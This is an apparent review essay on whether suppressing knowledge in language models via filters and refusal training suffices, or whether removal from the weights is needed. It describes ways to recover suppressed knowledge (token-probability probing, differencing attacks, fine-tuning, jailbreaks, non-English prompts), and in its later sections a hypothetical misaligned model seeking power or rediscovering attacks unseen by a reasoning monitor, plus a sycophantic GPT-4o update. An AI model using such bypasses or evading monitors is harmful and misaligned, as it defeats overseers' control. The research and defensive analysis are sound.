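# When hiding a language model's knowledge is enough, and when it must leave the weights

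## Suppression, removal and the five kinds of access

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its abilities come from its weights, the billions of numbers that a developer adjusts during training until the model is good at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of writing. The weights store much of what that writing contains, including chemistry, song lyrics and occasionally someone's phone number. The developer may later decide that the model should not output some of this information.

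Suppression keeps knowledge out of a model's outputs, though the knowledge may remain in the weights. Removal takes it out of the weights, so that recovering it takes about as much effort as learning it from scratch. Suppression is much easier and may be enough for many purposes. Whether it is enough depends on who has access to the model, what they can do to it, and why the developer wants the knowledge gone. Safety-driven removal aims to prevent harmful use, while compliance-driven removal aims to satisfy a law, a court or a regulator, each of which may define deletion differently.

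Neither suppression nor removal works like deleting a row from a database. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find the particular weights that hold one training example and cut them out. Each fact depends on many weights that also serve other facts. The developer therefore has to add controls outside the model, or retrain some or all of it and hope that it keeps its other knowledge.

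### Controls around the model and controls inside it

Most people use a model that a company runs on its own machines, and they never handle the weights. The company starts every conversation with a system prompt, which is text that might tell the model not to give out private contact details. An input filter checks the user's message before the model receives it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user sees it. A filter can be a search for forbidden words or a second model trained to classify text. These methods are all forms of inference-time suppression, which acts while the model runs and doesn't change the weights.

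A filter can score very well on a test. In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) tried one on TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, some of whom a model must forget. Their filter searched the question and the answer for the full name of any author on the forget list and, if it found one, replaced the answer with an apology. It caught every question when the list held 1% or 5% of the authors, and 99.7% when it held 10%, missing only one exchange that used just a surname. They presented this result as a warning about the benchmark, since real people are harder to identify by name. Filtering also raises a problem of completeness, because a filter that blocks a phone number has to hold the number, or something derived from it. Bogen and colleagues similarly say that a filter can block Spiderman only if some part of the system can recognise him.

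In refusal training, the developer trains the finished model further on examples in which a certain kind of request gets the answer "I can't help with that". This changes the weights, so the refusals persist when someone removes the system prompt and the filters. But the training teaches the model how to respond to these requests without trying to erase the knowledge needed to answer them. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) therefore class it as suppression in *SoK*, an overview that sorts methods by what they aim to do.

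Weight-level unlearning changes a trained model's weights so that it loses chosen knowledge. The developer starts with a forget set, the data or facts that the model is to lose, and usually a retain set of material that it should keep. The best-known method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set. If L stands for the model's prediction error on a set of texts, the developer looks for weights that make

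λ · L(retain) − L(forget)

as small as possible. The second term rewards bad predictions on the forget set. The first protects everything else, and λ sets how strongly. With λ too low the model's general ability suffers badly, and with λ too high it hardly forgets. The name "unlearning" states the aim, and the result may be only suppression: Ren and colleagues conclude that gradient ascent in practice mostly teaches a model to answer badly whenever the forbidden subject turns up in the prompt.

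### What would count as removal

Unlearning is usually judged against a model that never saw the forget set. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a July 2026 survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, gives the standard form. If D is the training data, F the forget set and A the training procedure, the developer has the model A(D) and wants the model A(D without F). Unlearning succeeds to the extent that it makes the first model resemble the second.

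"Something like" needs care, because training involves chance. Two runs on identical data start from different random numbers and end with different weights, so a comparison of two individual models proves little. The formal definitions compare probabilities instead. Exact unlearning produces any given model with the same probability as retraining would. The approximate version allows some slack. For every set T of possible models,

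Pr(unlearned model is in T) ≤ e^ε · Pr(retrained model is in T) + δ

where ε and δ are small numbers that the developer chooses. With both at zero the two procedures become indistinguishable.

Ren and colleagues instead define the target by the distance between the outputs of the unlearned model and those of the retrained one. A good enough set of filters could meet that standard without changing the weights. Thaker and colleagues accept this where users have only API access and nobody requires a match in the weights. When someone holds the weights and can train them further, a match in outputs is little evidence that the knowledge is out of reach. A better test is relearning, which measures how much further training it takes to bring back what a model seemed to have lost. *DETER* (2026) counts how many tokens of medical text it takes to restore a model to the level of one trained on unfiltered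 data. If an unlearned model gets there much faster than a model that never had the knowledge, unlearning had not removed the knowledge.

Retraining a large model from scratch without the offending data is prohibitively expensive and discards all the earlier work. Bogen and colleagues point out that many thousands of people might each ask for a deletion. A developer could collect requests and retrain periodically, which would take fewer runs, but still many. SISA, which is also exact, requires less retraining. It splits the training data into parts and saves intermediate copies of the model, so a developer has to redo only some of the training after a deletion. But it has to be in place before training starts, so it can't be used on models that already exist, and Shankar and colleagues judge its overhead too high at the scale of language models anyway.

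The developer can also use pretraining data filtering, which leaves unwanted material out of the training data. This requires knowing in advance what to leave out, but a person whose phone number appears on a forgotten club website will normally complain only after the model has been trained.

Even perfect retraining without certain documents doesn't guarantee that a model can't produce the information in them. Bogen and colleagues point out that if developers delete every document containing a phone number and train again, the new model may still produce the number, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Their health example is more worrying. A model trained on data about many people similar to a patient could combine what it learned with details a user types in, and infer the patient's condition without ever having seen the patient's records.

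### Who can reach the model

A closed API is a service that takes prompts and returns outputs while the developer keeps the weights. A chat website gives much the same access. The user controls only the prompt, although a business that builds a product on the API often writes the system prompt too.

A fine-tuning API lets customers train a private version of the model without receiving the weights. They upload examples, and the provider runs the training and hosts the result. Because the customers' examples change the weights, refusal training and unlearning are much less secure than they are behind a closed API.

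Internal use covers the developer's own staff and contractors, whose access varies. Someone in accounts may have the same chat window as the public. A researcher studying the model may need it without filters, and may also be able to fine-tune it and load checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

Two other kinds of access are stolen weights, which an intruder or a disloyal employee has copied, and open weights, which anyone may download, run and change. In both cases, the holder can run the model on their own computers without a system prompt or filters and train it on any data, and the developer cannot recall the copy. The cases differ in how many people hold the weights and which version they hold. A careful developer finishes unlearning before an open release, but a thief may get a version from before unlearning.

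### The details that a threat model should state

Closed APIs differ in how much hidden knowledge they expose. Some return the probabilities of the most likely candidates for each token along with the answer. After unlearning, for example, a model might give a wrong phone number but still rank the right digit second at each position, with a suspiciously high probability. A user could then recover the whole number by adding each correct digit to the prompt before asking for the next.

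How many queries a service permits matters because many services answer the same prompt differently each time. If one answer in a thousand reveals the number, a user has about a 10% chance of seeing it in a hundred independent attempts and about a 63% chance in a thousand. The user still has to recognise it, though seeing the same number repeatedly helps. If a service always gives the same reply to the same prompt, the user has to reword the prompt for each new attempt.

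Suppressing or removing knowledge can be pointless if users can still query an older version of the model. They can also compare its answers with the new version's, and any differences may point to what the developer tried to delete. Thaker and colleagues call this comparison a differencing attack.

They raise these details as part of a complaint. Most unlearning papers, they found, do not say under what conditions the forgetting should hold, so readers cannot compare one method fairly with another. They want each paper to define a threat model, which is a statement of who might seek the knowledge, what access they have and how much effort they will spend. Their list of things to specify, which they offer only as a start, has four headings:

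- the queries, which may be ordinary questions, the worst questions that an honest but curious person could think of, or deliberately corrupted text
- the weights, and whether the adversary can download or fine-tune them
- the API, including token probabilities, query limits and whether identical prompts get identical replies
- time, meaning whether earlier versions stay within reach

The list does not distinguish between a thief, an employee and a member of the public with an open model. But it does allow a method to count as good if it does a limited job well. A defence against arbitrary strings of characters may reasonably reduce general ability more than a defence against ordinary customers alone. Without a stated threat model, reviewers tend to test every method against every known attack. Thaker and colleagues add that a developer can specify any restriction but should ask whether it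 is realistic, and that keeping people away from the weights is more realistic than controlling what they type.

In their own experiments, they assumed about the mildest adversary possible, someone who asks normal questions on the topic in plain English. Even these questions exposed failures. They joined two TOFU questions into one prompt, the first about an author the model should have forgotten and the second about one it should remember. One unlearned model refused to answer either. Another method, ECO, which uses a classifier to spot forbidden questions, let the prompt through and answered both correctly. Both methods had done respectably on the original benchmark, where each question concerns a single author.

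Some later papers state their assumptions explicitly. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (2026) assumes that the developer chooses what the model should forget, and considers a fine-tuning API whose customers may upload hostile data. The practical question is how efficiently the provider can reapply the unlearning after each customer's training run.

The terms "black-box", "gray-box" and "white-box" can mislead because papers apply them to different people. Shankar and colleagues use them for adversaries. A black-box adversary can only send prompts and see outputs, a gray-box adversary also knows such things as the model's architecture or that someone has applied unlearning to it, and a white-box adversary has full access to the weights. *CBD* (2026) uses the same labels for the person doing the unlearning, and there "gray-box" means being able to correct the model's token scores.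 A "black-box unlearning method" in that sense works without access to the weights, but the label doesn't indicate how well the method resists an attacker who has them.

### One phone number, five kinds of access

Chatbots have given out real people's phone numbers. Pérez Colomé (2026) describes a Spanish engineer who received at least eight calls or messages between August and October from strangers looking for a pharmacy, a bicycle shop or a load of mangoes. When he could trace the source, it was mostly Google's Gemini Flash, and once ChatGPT. Gizmodo (2026) mentions a software developer in Israel who had similar trouble with Gemini. Neither account shows that a model had memorised the number. A chatbot may also find a number on a web page during a search, or invent one that happens to belong to somebody. Unlearning would not stop a chatbot from finding a number on a live web page.

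Suppose, however, that a model has memorised a private number, and that the developer has done everything short of retraining. The system prompt forbids giving out private numbers, the input filter looks for requests for them, and the output filter blocks this specific number. The developer has also trained the model to refuse and has applied weight-level unlearning.

| Access | What the user can switch off | What remains |
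|---|---|---|
| Closed API | Nothing directly, except the system prompt where customers write their own. The user can still search for wordings that slip past. | Both filters, refusal training, unlearning |
| Fine-tuning API | Refusal training, and possibly the unlearning, by training on chosen examples. Often the system prompt too. | Both filters, and any screening of the customer's training data |
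| Internal use | Depends on the job. A researcher with the raw model can drop the prompt and filters, fine-tune, or load a checkpoint from before the unlearning. | Permissions and logs. Staff with only a chat window face the same controls as the public. |
| Stolen weights | The prompt and both filters at once, refusal training with some further training, and the unlearning if it only suppressed the number | Removal, if the developer achieved it in the copy that the thief took |
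| Open release | The same as with stolen weights, for anyone who downloads the file | Removal, if the developer achieved it before release |

The second row is marked "possibly" because whether fine-tuning brings the number back depends on what the unlearning did. Ren and colleagues cite work in which a little training on related, harmless material revived knowledge that a model had apparently lost. Someone might therefore recover the private number by training the model on other people's published numbers.

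The case for removal is also stronger for a phone number than for, say, virology. A thief with textbooks and computing time can teach virology to a model that lacks it, but to teach it a phone number, the thief must already have the number. If the number is gone from the weights, further training can at best produce guesses.

### A proposed match between threats and depth of forgetting

Shankar and colleagues distinguish three levels of forgetting to try to settle, in general, how deep it has to go. With behavioural suppression, the model no longer produces the material under standard prompts, though the knowledge may persist in the weights. Representation-level attenuation weakens the knowledge inside the model but may leave it partly recoverable. True forgetting, which corresponds to removal, makes the model equivalent in both its behaviour and its internals to one trained without the forget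 set. For each kind of threat, they name a likely adversary and the least depth they think gives a meaningful defence.

| Threat | Adversary's access | Minimum depth |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised personal information | Gray-box, testing what the model memorised or relearning it | Representation-level attenuation |
| Hazardous knowledge, such as weapons design | Black-box to white-box | True forgetting |
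| Copyrighted text | Black-box, extracting it word for word | Behavioural suppression |
| Hallucinated (invented) facts | Black-box, in ordinary use | Representation-level attenuation |
| Backdoors, hidden triggers that someone planted in the training data | White-box | True forgetting |

Shankar and colleagues report that no method they reviewed reliably achieves true forgetting. The table grades only what unlearning does to the model and leaves out the filters around it, which an outside user cannot remove. It therefore seems too strong to conclude from the table that developers have no adequate defence against the misuse of hazardous knowledge, even behind a closed API. The row for invented facts is also odd because, as Shankar and colleagues concede, if no document taught the model a falsehood, the developer has nothing to put in the forget set.

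The larger problem is that the survey gives each threat a single answer, regardless of the adversary's access. The memorised phone number belongs in the first row, where attenuation is listed as enough. But according to the same survey, attenuation only makes extraction harder for a gray-box adversary, and only true forgetting gives any protection once someone has the weights. By that reasoning, attenuation would adequately protect the number while the model stayed behind an API, but the number would be exposed as soon as the developer published the model.

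## The view that controlling outputs is enough

Suppose a developer runs two systems, both behind a closed API. One uses a model that never learned a certain phone number, and the other uses a model that did learn it, with a filter that always blocks it. If both systems give the same answer to every prompt, nobody can learn more from the filtered one, and it costs far less because it needs no retraining. This reasoning seems sound, but people dispute whether a real filter can meet the condition, and for which users.

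Thaker, Maurya and colleagues (2024) gave the first full statement of this view in *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs*. They concede that guardrails, meaning system prompts and filters, fail any definition of unlearning that compares a model's weights with those of a retrained model. But API users can't make that comparison, and most unlearning benchmarks test only outputs. Thaker and colleagues also doubt that fine-tuning a model to forget is "true" unlearning, because other researchers had already extracted supposedly forgotten material from fine-tuned models. In their view, nobody had shown that either approach was more robust or that either satisfied the law.

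Their threat model is narrow. The user sees only the current model's outputs and can't compare them with an older version's. The user is also "honest but curious", meaning they ask ordinary questions about the withdrawn information but don't design prompts to break the defence or adjust their next question based on the last answer. Read literally, this last condition excludes the many innocent people who rephrase a question when a chatbot refuses it.

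### What simple guardrails achieved

Thaker and colleagues first tested a prompt that told the model to forget certain people in TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors. The prompt made no difference to the answers. They then added filters to the model's output. In each cell of the table below, the first figure is the percentage of forbidden questions that the system declined to answer, and the second is the percentage of other questions that it answered correctly.

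| Filter | 2 authors to forget | 10 authors | 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for the author's name | 100 / 100 | 94 / 100 | 92 / 100 |
| GPT-4, asked whether the text concerns a listed author | 95 / 99.8 | 97.5 / 99.6 | 92.2 / 99.5 |
| Llama-2 7B, a much smaller model, asked the same | 82.5 / 75.3 | 99.5 / 9.9 | 92.5 / 21.2 |
| Llama-2 7B with a classifier trained for the task | 97 / 99 | 99 / 99 | 97 / 93 |

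Searching answers for names never blocked a harmless one, but with twenty authors on the list it let through 8% of the forbidden ones, probably because some answers don't repeat the name. When the small Llama model was given ten names to watch for, it blocked nearly every answer, harmless or not. Training a classifier on top of the same model mostly fixed this, at a cost a university laboratory could easily afford.

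Prompts worked better on a famous subject, the Harry Potter books. Ronen Eldan and Mark Russinovich had fine-tuned Llama-2 7B to forget the books and scored its familiarity with them from 0 to 5 on 300 questions. Thaker and colleagues instead told the original model to answer as if it had never known the books. This halved its score, though fine-tuning lowered it further. GPT-4 with the same instruction scored lower than all the Llama models, including the fine-tuned ones, which suggests that the method improves as models get better at following instructions. In one failure, Llama-2 was asked about a potion that gives the drinker someone else's appearance, said it had never heard of one, and then named Polyjuice Potion.

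The instruction, a sentence about a children's book, also hurt Llama-2's performance on unrelated questions. On HellaSwag, a common-sense test in which a model picks the most plausible of four endings to a short passage, its accuracy fell from 0.577 to 0.189, below the roughly 0.25 expected from guessing. The fine-tuned model scored 0.557. The instruction's effect was uneven, as scores on two other general tests hardly changed and a third fell by about ten points. A system prompt accompanies every question, relevant or not, which is a good reason to prefer controls that act only when a forbidden subject comes up.

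Such controls work only if the text they check shows whether the knowledge is dangerous. WMDP is a multiple-choice test of knowledge that could help someone make weapons or attack computers. The model answers with a single letter, so an output filter can't detect dangerous knowledge in it. Thaker and colleagues filtered the questions instead, and had the model answer wrongly if a question seemed too advanced for a college exam. Accuracy in biology fell from 63.7% to 47.5%, whereas RMU, which changes the model's weights, lowered it to 31.2%. A trained classifier matched RMU and did much less harm to the model's performance on ordinary virology, but they had to train it on half of the benchmark's questions. When they trained it on the scientific articles supplied with the benchmark, it did no better than chance, presumably because articles don't look like exam questions.

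The practical case for suppression has grown stronger since then. *ICCU* (Pan and Wang, 2026) turns each batch of deletion requests into a few refusal rules in plain English, and applies a rule only to prompts close to its subject. On Qwen3-14B, this cut accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 79.6% to 27.1%, about chance, while the score on MMLU, a broad exam, fell only from 74.7% to 73.1%. Gradient ascent suppressed the biology equally well but left the MMLU score at 23.9%, so the model had lost nearly all its other knowledge too.

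*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* (Turani, Parraga and colleagues, 2026) describes GUARD-IT, a method that changes a model's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer, while the model runs. GUARD-IT stores directions in the activations that correspond to the material to forget. When a prompt resembles that material, it turns the activations away from the stored direction. For other prompts, the model runs unmodified. GUARD-IT's results stayed steady over ten successive deletion requests, while half of the runs that changed the weights in the same comparison ended with a score of zero on a combined measure of forgetting and usefulness. The developer can also reverse a request, which matters if someone sends one by mistake or a court overturns it.

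### Whether release makes removal moot

Publishing a model's weights defeats output filters, but Thaker and colleagues argue that it also makes removal pointless when the purpose is privacy. If a developer released a model before somebody asked for their data to be deleted, the old copies keep the data whatever the developer does next, so unlearning "may be moot". They conclude that unlearning for privacy is meaningful only where the developer has kept the weights and the adversary has only API access. In that setting, only the outputs matter, and a filter can protect them as well as fine-tuning can.

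They are right about the old copies. Anyone who wants the removed text and has the earlier file will use that file, because the text is easier to extract from it. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* (2025) gives some idea of how much easier. On its measure of how often removed text could be extracted, using a benchmark of news and books, Llama-2 7B scored 0.424 before exact unlearning and 0.014 after it.

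The inference is too broad, though, because it covers requests that arrive after release but not removal before release. A developer who removes the data first never releases a copy containing it, and has good reason to remove it, because the developer's output filter won't be in place when others run the model. Removal before release is also feasible for some kinds of knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained models from scratch on data without texts on dual-use biology (biology with both peaceful and harmful applications), and the models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training meant to teach it to them. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compares such filtering with the unlearning method RMU, and finds that the largest models tested needed 13 times fewer tokens to relearn the material after RMU than after the strictest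 filtering. Both results concern removal before release, so neither helps a person who complains afterwards.

Even a late request can still help. Developers release new models, often trained on much of the same data, and people who download only the new one will have the phone number only if the developer left it in. The argument also overlooks theft, because it divides models into those that are already public and those that people will only ever reach through an API. A model whose weights somebody steals next year belongs to neither group. The thief has no older public copy to fall back on, so what the developer removed before the theft matters.

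In a footnote, Thaker and colleagues allow that safety may be different from privacy. A business that builds on an open model has a stronger incentive to install an update that removes harmful or toxic material, since the update protects its customers and might save it from being sued. An earlier release may therefore matter less. This is plausible for a company that runs a homework helper for children. But an update doesn't stop someone who keeps the old file because they want the harmful material, and with weapons that is the person to worry about.

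### Why removal would still need a filter

A better argument for controlling outputs is that a developer would have to do it even after removing the data perfectly. Bogen and colleagues develop this argument through five mismatches between what people want from unlearning and what it does. The first is that suppressing outputs leaves training data in the model. The second is that removing the data doesn't guarantee what the model will output. The third and fourth are that a model is distinct from its outputs, and that those outputs are distinct from how people use them. The fifth is that both approaches tend to damage knowledge that nobody meant to change.

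The argument that removing information from a model can't guarantee what it outputs rests on the model's ability to generalise. One example is CommonCanvas, an image generator whose developers trained it only on pictures with Creative Commons licences. The training set has no unlicensed pictures of Mickey Mouse, but it includes people's own photographs of him from places like Disney World, and the generator can produce a recognisable Mickey from these. It's difficult to say how much more the developers should have deleted. A developer who wants a model to lose Spiderman can delete the official pictures, which leaves the Halloween costumes, or delete everything to do with comic books, spiders and the colours red and blue, which also removes much that the model should keep.

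Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) measured the problem for text in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They trained language models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and collected 50-token passages that a model could finish word for word when given the first half. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new models could still finish about 40% of the passages. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) reports the same experiment on OLMo-2-1B with 1,000 memorised passages, and the retrained model could still finish a significant share of them.

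Most of that 40% is not evidence that removal is futile. Many of the surviving passages had near-duplicates or overlapping fragments elsewhere in the data, and others followed patterns so simple, such as counting, that a model could finish them without having seen them. When Liu and colleagues also deleted partial matches, the share fell to about 1%. Thorough deletion therefore prevents nearly all verbatim copying of this kind. But the experiment does show that removing a document can leave its text elsewhere in the data, so a developer who deletes one file at an author's request may well leave most of the text behind in pieces.

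Removed knowledge can also come back through the prompt. Shumailov, Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *UnUnlearning*, start from in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task or a fact from the text in front of it without any change to its weights. Let M be the original model, M′ the model after unlearning and x a question on the forbidden subject. A user who can find a suitable explanation c to put before the question may get

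M′(c + x) ≈ M(x)

so that the unlearned model answers about as well as the original. They call this ununlearning. Their toy example is a model that has perfectly unlearned tigers. It still has cats, size and stripes, so a user need only explain that a tiger is a big striped cat. The developer could delete stripes as well, but the model needs stripes for zebras. In the serious version, a model has lost all acquaintance with the word "bomb" and kept its chemistry, and the user describes a substance with certain properties without using the word.

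Even a model that never saw the material can read about it in a prompt, so better unlearning doesn't solve this. O'Brien and colleagues found that their own models, which lacked the filtered biology, could use it when somebody supplied it in the context, as a search tool might. Shumailov and colleagues conclude that developers will need content filtering whatever they do to the weights. They expect filtering to have limits too, partly because whether a question is harmless often depends on its context.

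The strength of this argument depends on what the user lacks. Shumailov and colleagues rightly exclude privacy, since anyone who can type a stranger's phone number into a prompt already has it. Ununlearning matters when people have the facts, or could find them, but don't understand them. Bogen and colleagues describe a user who has obtained a recipe for a toxic molecule and needs somebody to explain the difficult parts. Removing the recipe from the model doesn't stop that user, but it does make things harder for one who hasn't found the recipe.

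Ununlearning favours filters only when the model is behind an API. To bring removed knowledge back, a user has to put it in the prompt, where the API's input filter can examine it. Someone who runs an open model at home can paste in the same material without a filter examining it. For open weights, then, ununlearning is a reason to think that removal isn't enough, but it doesn't support the idea that suppression is enough.

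Bogen and colleagues suspect that the interested parties often care mainly about outputs, and they think researchers who want to influence policy might do well to focus on outputs too. They don't claim that suppression is sufficient. They say that filters will inevitably make mistakes, and that even a perfect filter couldn't control how an answer is used. The details of a single chemical reaction are harmless in the hands of nearly everyone who asks for them, but may be the one piece someone else needs to cause harm. A filter also has to recognise what it blocks, so information removed from the model may still be present elsewhere in the system. Anyone who builds a service on open weights has to supply their own filters. Some laws may require the information itself to be removed, in which case controlling outputs would not satisfy them.

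### What the view has to assume

The case for suppression holds only while nobody outside the developer's control can run the model. Turani and colleagues acknowledge this limit for GUARD-IT, which they offer for "closed-weight serving". When a developer releases the weights, they regard GUARD-IT as an addition to weight-level removal rather than a replacement for it, because anyone with the weights can discard the stored directions and get the original model back.

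Whether controlling outputs is enough also depends on what counts as an output. Turani and colleagues kept GUARD-IT's method of detecting forbidden questions but replaced its intervention with an instruction to refuse. On TOFU's smallest forget set, the instruction scored 0.13 on a measure of forgetting where 1 is complete, while GUARD-IT scored 0.68. The instruction scored low because the measure depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which a polite refusal barely changes. The team also applied TOFU's statistical test of whether a model can be distinguished from one that never saw the material, in which a p-value above 0.05 is a pass. GUARD-IT passed with 0.77 and the refusals failed with 0.003. Both failed when there was five times as much to forget.

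Thaker and colleagues had admitted in advance that their filters would fail this test. They argued that an API user has no retrained model to compare with, so the test may reject defences that work well against realistic users. That seems right for a service that returns only text, but wrong for one that also returns token probabilities, unless its filter withholds those along with the answer. Even in a text-only service, a refusal reveals some information, because a model that had not been trained on the subject would answer differently. Shumailov and colleagues point out that if a model refuses to explain one particular chemical recipe, a malicious user learns which recipe is worth looking for.

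Even honest users can get past a filter by accident, for example by asking a question in their own language. Pan and Wang rebuilt the trained classifier from the 2024 experiments and gave it TOFU questions in several languages. It caught every forbidden question in English, but only 49% to 80% in French, depending on the size of the forget set, 12% to 33% in Portuguese, and at most 20% in Russian. Their own filter, which uses a model that places sentences with similar meanings close together across languages, caught at least 92% in each of the three other languages, but it also refused up to 12% of the harmless questions in Russian. A developer who anticipates this weakness can therefore fix it, though ordinary users may have some harmless questions refused. Determined users, who look for such weaknesses, are a harder test.

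The filter also has to be protected. GUARD-IT's stored directions come from the material that the model is supposed to forget, and Turani and colleagues warn that these directions need protecting too. Pan and Wang reduce the exposure by deleting the original data once they have written their rules. They keep only the rules and some numerical summaries, from which they say nobody can recover the originals. A rule against giving out one person's phone number has to identify the person, but it doesn't have to contain the number. But a filter of this kind judges the request, so it can miss the number if it appears in the answer to an unrelated question. Only a filter that can recognise the number will stop it there.

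Last, the view assumes that the developer owes people a certain kind of output, not a certain state of the weights. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) notes that inference-time methods never produce an unlearned set of weights, so an auditor has no evidence of deletion to inspect in them. *Generative Model Unlearning* (2025) recommends that anyone who works only through an API should state whether they offer suppression, control of access or evidence of removal, and should not claim removal unless attempts to recover the information have failed. The gap between controlling outputs and changing the weights is widest with methods such as *CBD*, which needs only the model's final responses. A business that rents a model could use it to keep a customer's number out of its own product, but the number would still be in the provider's weights and could still appear in every other product built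 on them.

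## The view that knowledge should leave the weights

A filter protects a phone number only while it is running, so some researchers conclude that the developer should remove the number from the model itself. In the narrow version of this view, removal matters mainly when outsiders have the weights, because the developer released them or somebody stole them, while the broad version holds that it also matters behind a closed API.

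### When outsiders have the weights

The narrow version needs little experimental support, since anyone who has the weights can remove the filters and retrain the model. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, add that people can share the models they have altered, and that nobody can monitor them centrally. They think filters are still worth releasing with an open model for people who want them, but leave filters off their list of safeguards for such models because users can disable them so easily.

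A developer can still correct a mistake in a closed model after release. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It can't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open model downloaded over 3 million times a month.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) acknowledges that many users lack the skill or motive to remove an open model's safeguards, and focuses its concern on a few highly motivated ones. Most users' lack of skill or motive offers limited protection, because one person can remove the safeguards and others can download the result. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

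Theft has much the same effect. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from AI, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) therefore want developers to guard the weights closely.

Applying an unlearning method shortly before release doesn't meet the narrow version's demand if the method only suppresses the knowledge. One proposed remedy is to follow suppression with distillation, which means training a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the suppressed model's outputs. The new model learns only what appears in the old one's outputs. If the suppression was weak, those outputs may still contain enough for the new model to pick up the knowledge.

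Even completely removing knowledge from a model doesn't stop someone from teaching it again later. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) therefore examines whether a released model can acquire a forbidden ability from new data. Casper and colleagues think enough training on enough data will defeat any safeguard, so developers can at most make that training burdensome.

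### Roger's case for removal behind a closed API

The broad version is harder to defend, because a developer who runs the only copy of a model can check every prompt and every answer. Fabien Roger's *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (2024) gives several reasons why the contents of the weights still matter.

He begins with jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse. Earlier unlearning research often treated resistance to jailbreaks as a sign of success. But a model can resist every known jailbreak and still contain information that a new one could extract. Researchers at Microsoft and UMass recovered supposedly forgotten facts in up to 84.3% of their tests, according to eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026).

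Shah and colleagues also doubt that training can make a model resist every jailbreak. They compare the problem with that of image classifiers, programs that label pictures. Despite a decade of work and over 9,000 papers, anyone who can see inside a classifier can still easily find pictures that fool it. A closed API has filters as well as refusal training, but O'Brien and colleagues, who removed biology from their models' training data, expect some attacks to get past the filters too. A developer may be able to tolerate one successful attack in a million if it reveals a harmless fact, but not if it reveals instructions for making a pathogen.

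Removal would also change what a developer has to prove in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Shah and colleagues describe one type of safety case that rests on inability, meaning that the model can't do the harmful thing at all. Another type rests on red teaming, in which the developer's own testers attack the safeguards. Real attackers may try harder than the testers, so Shah and colleagues suggest giving the testers advantages such as full knowledge of the defences. A developer who could show inability would not have to anticipate every attack. O'Brien and colleagues say that resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence of inability, so they think filtering the training data could help with closed models too. For unlearning, however, Shankar and colleagues say that nobody can currently certify that a method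 in use has removed knowledge rather than just hidden it.

Roger also doubts that companies can tell who is using their models. When a commenter on his essay suggested relying on ordinary security and authentication, Roger replied that a company can almost never know whether a Google account belongs to a student or a professional hacker, and that insiders may misuse a model as well. Insiders may also work without the filters that apply to the public. Constantin reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had these filters off during 133 million exchanges with contractors. But uncertainty about users is a reason to remove only knowledge that honest users can do without, because removal takes it away from them too.

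Most of the essay concerns a different adversary, the model itself. Roger argues that a misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend, would find it harder to take power from people if it lacked certain knowledge. It could hardly threaten anyone with a bioweapon if it knew no biology. If 90% of the software vulnerabilities it had learned about were fake, it would risk getting caught whenever it tried to use one. It would also struggle to plan a takeover if it had never read about how one might work or what precautions people had taken.

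This last argument applies even if only the developer's staff can use the model. An output filter may be little help, because a model could act on its knowledge without revealing it. But the argument is speculative. It assumes that a model might try to take power, and Roger offers no experiment in which missing knowledge stopped a model from doing so.

### What Roger thinks a developer could remove

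Roger sorts knowledge by how easily a model could get it back.

| Knowledge | Roger's view |
|---|---|
| Biology, especially virology, and most facts about the model's own situation, such as who runs the laboratory | Removable, and very hard to rediscover |
| Ways for a misaligned AI to gain power, and known software vulnerabilities, persuasion strategies and jailbreaks | Removable, though a model could probably rediscover them given enough time. Removal helps if people at least monitor the model's written reasoning. Models that work on defences would keep the relevant knowledge. |
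| Permitted knowledge that someone puts to a forbidden use, such as hacking skills taught through student exercises | Not removable without losing the permitted use |
| Anything that a model can read in its prompt or work out for itself | Not removable, so the developer needs other controls, such as monitoring |

He thinks the same approach could work for many skills. Programming in Python, for example, requires knowing the language's syntax and certain common patterns, which a developer could in principle remove as if they were facts.

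The last row is why he doesn't expect removal to prevent a takeover by a radically superintelligent system. As models improve, they can work out more from whatever the developer left in. Removal would help most while models are dangerous but can't yet reconstruct the removed knowledge. The protection in the second row might fail sooner, because a monitor that reads a model's reasoning won't catch it rediscovering an attack if it can do so without writing down the steps. Some facts are safer because a model can't deduce them however well it reasons, such as a stranger's phone number or the exact security arrangements at a particular data centre, though it might still find them by searching.

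When Roger wrote the essay, the available methods fell far short of this. He and Aghyad Deeb had tried to bring back unlearned facts by retraining models on other facts, and concluded that unlearning was much closer to refusal training than to removal. He still had hopes for training a model on documents containing false facts, so that it couldn't tell which of the things it had learned were true. The simplest version didn't work, and he worried that ordinary users would be misled or that somebody would catalogue the false facts. He also hoped that researchers who study how models work internally might learn to reverse memorisation, though he had no specific proposal. He also suggested keeping the information out of the training data.

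### Partial removal in closed models

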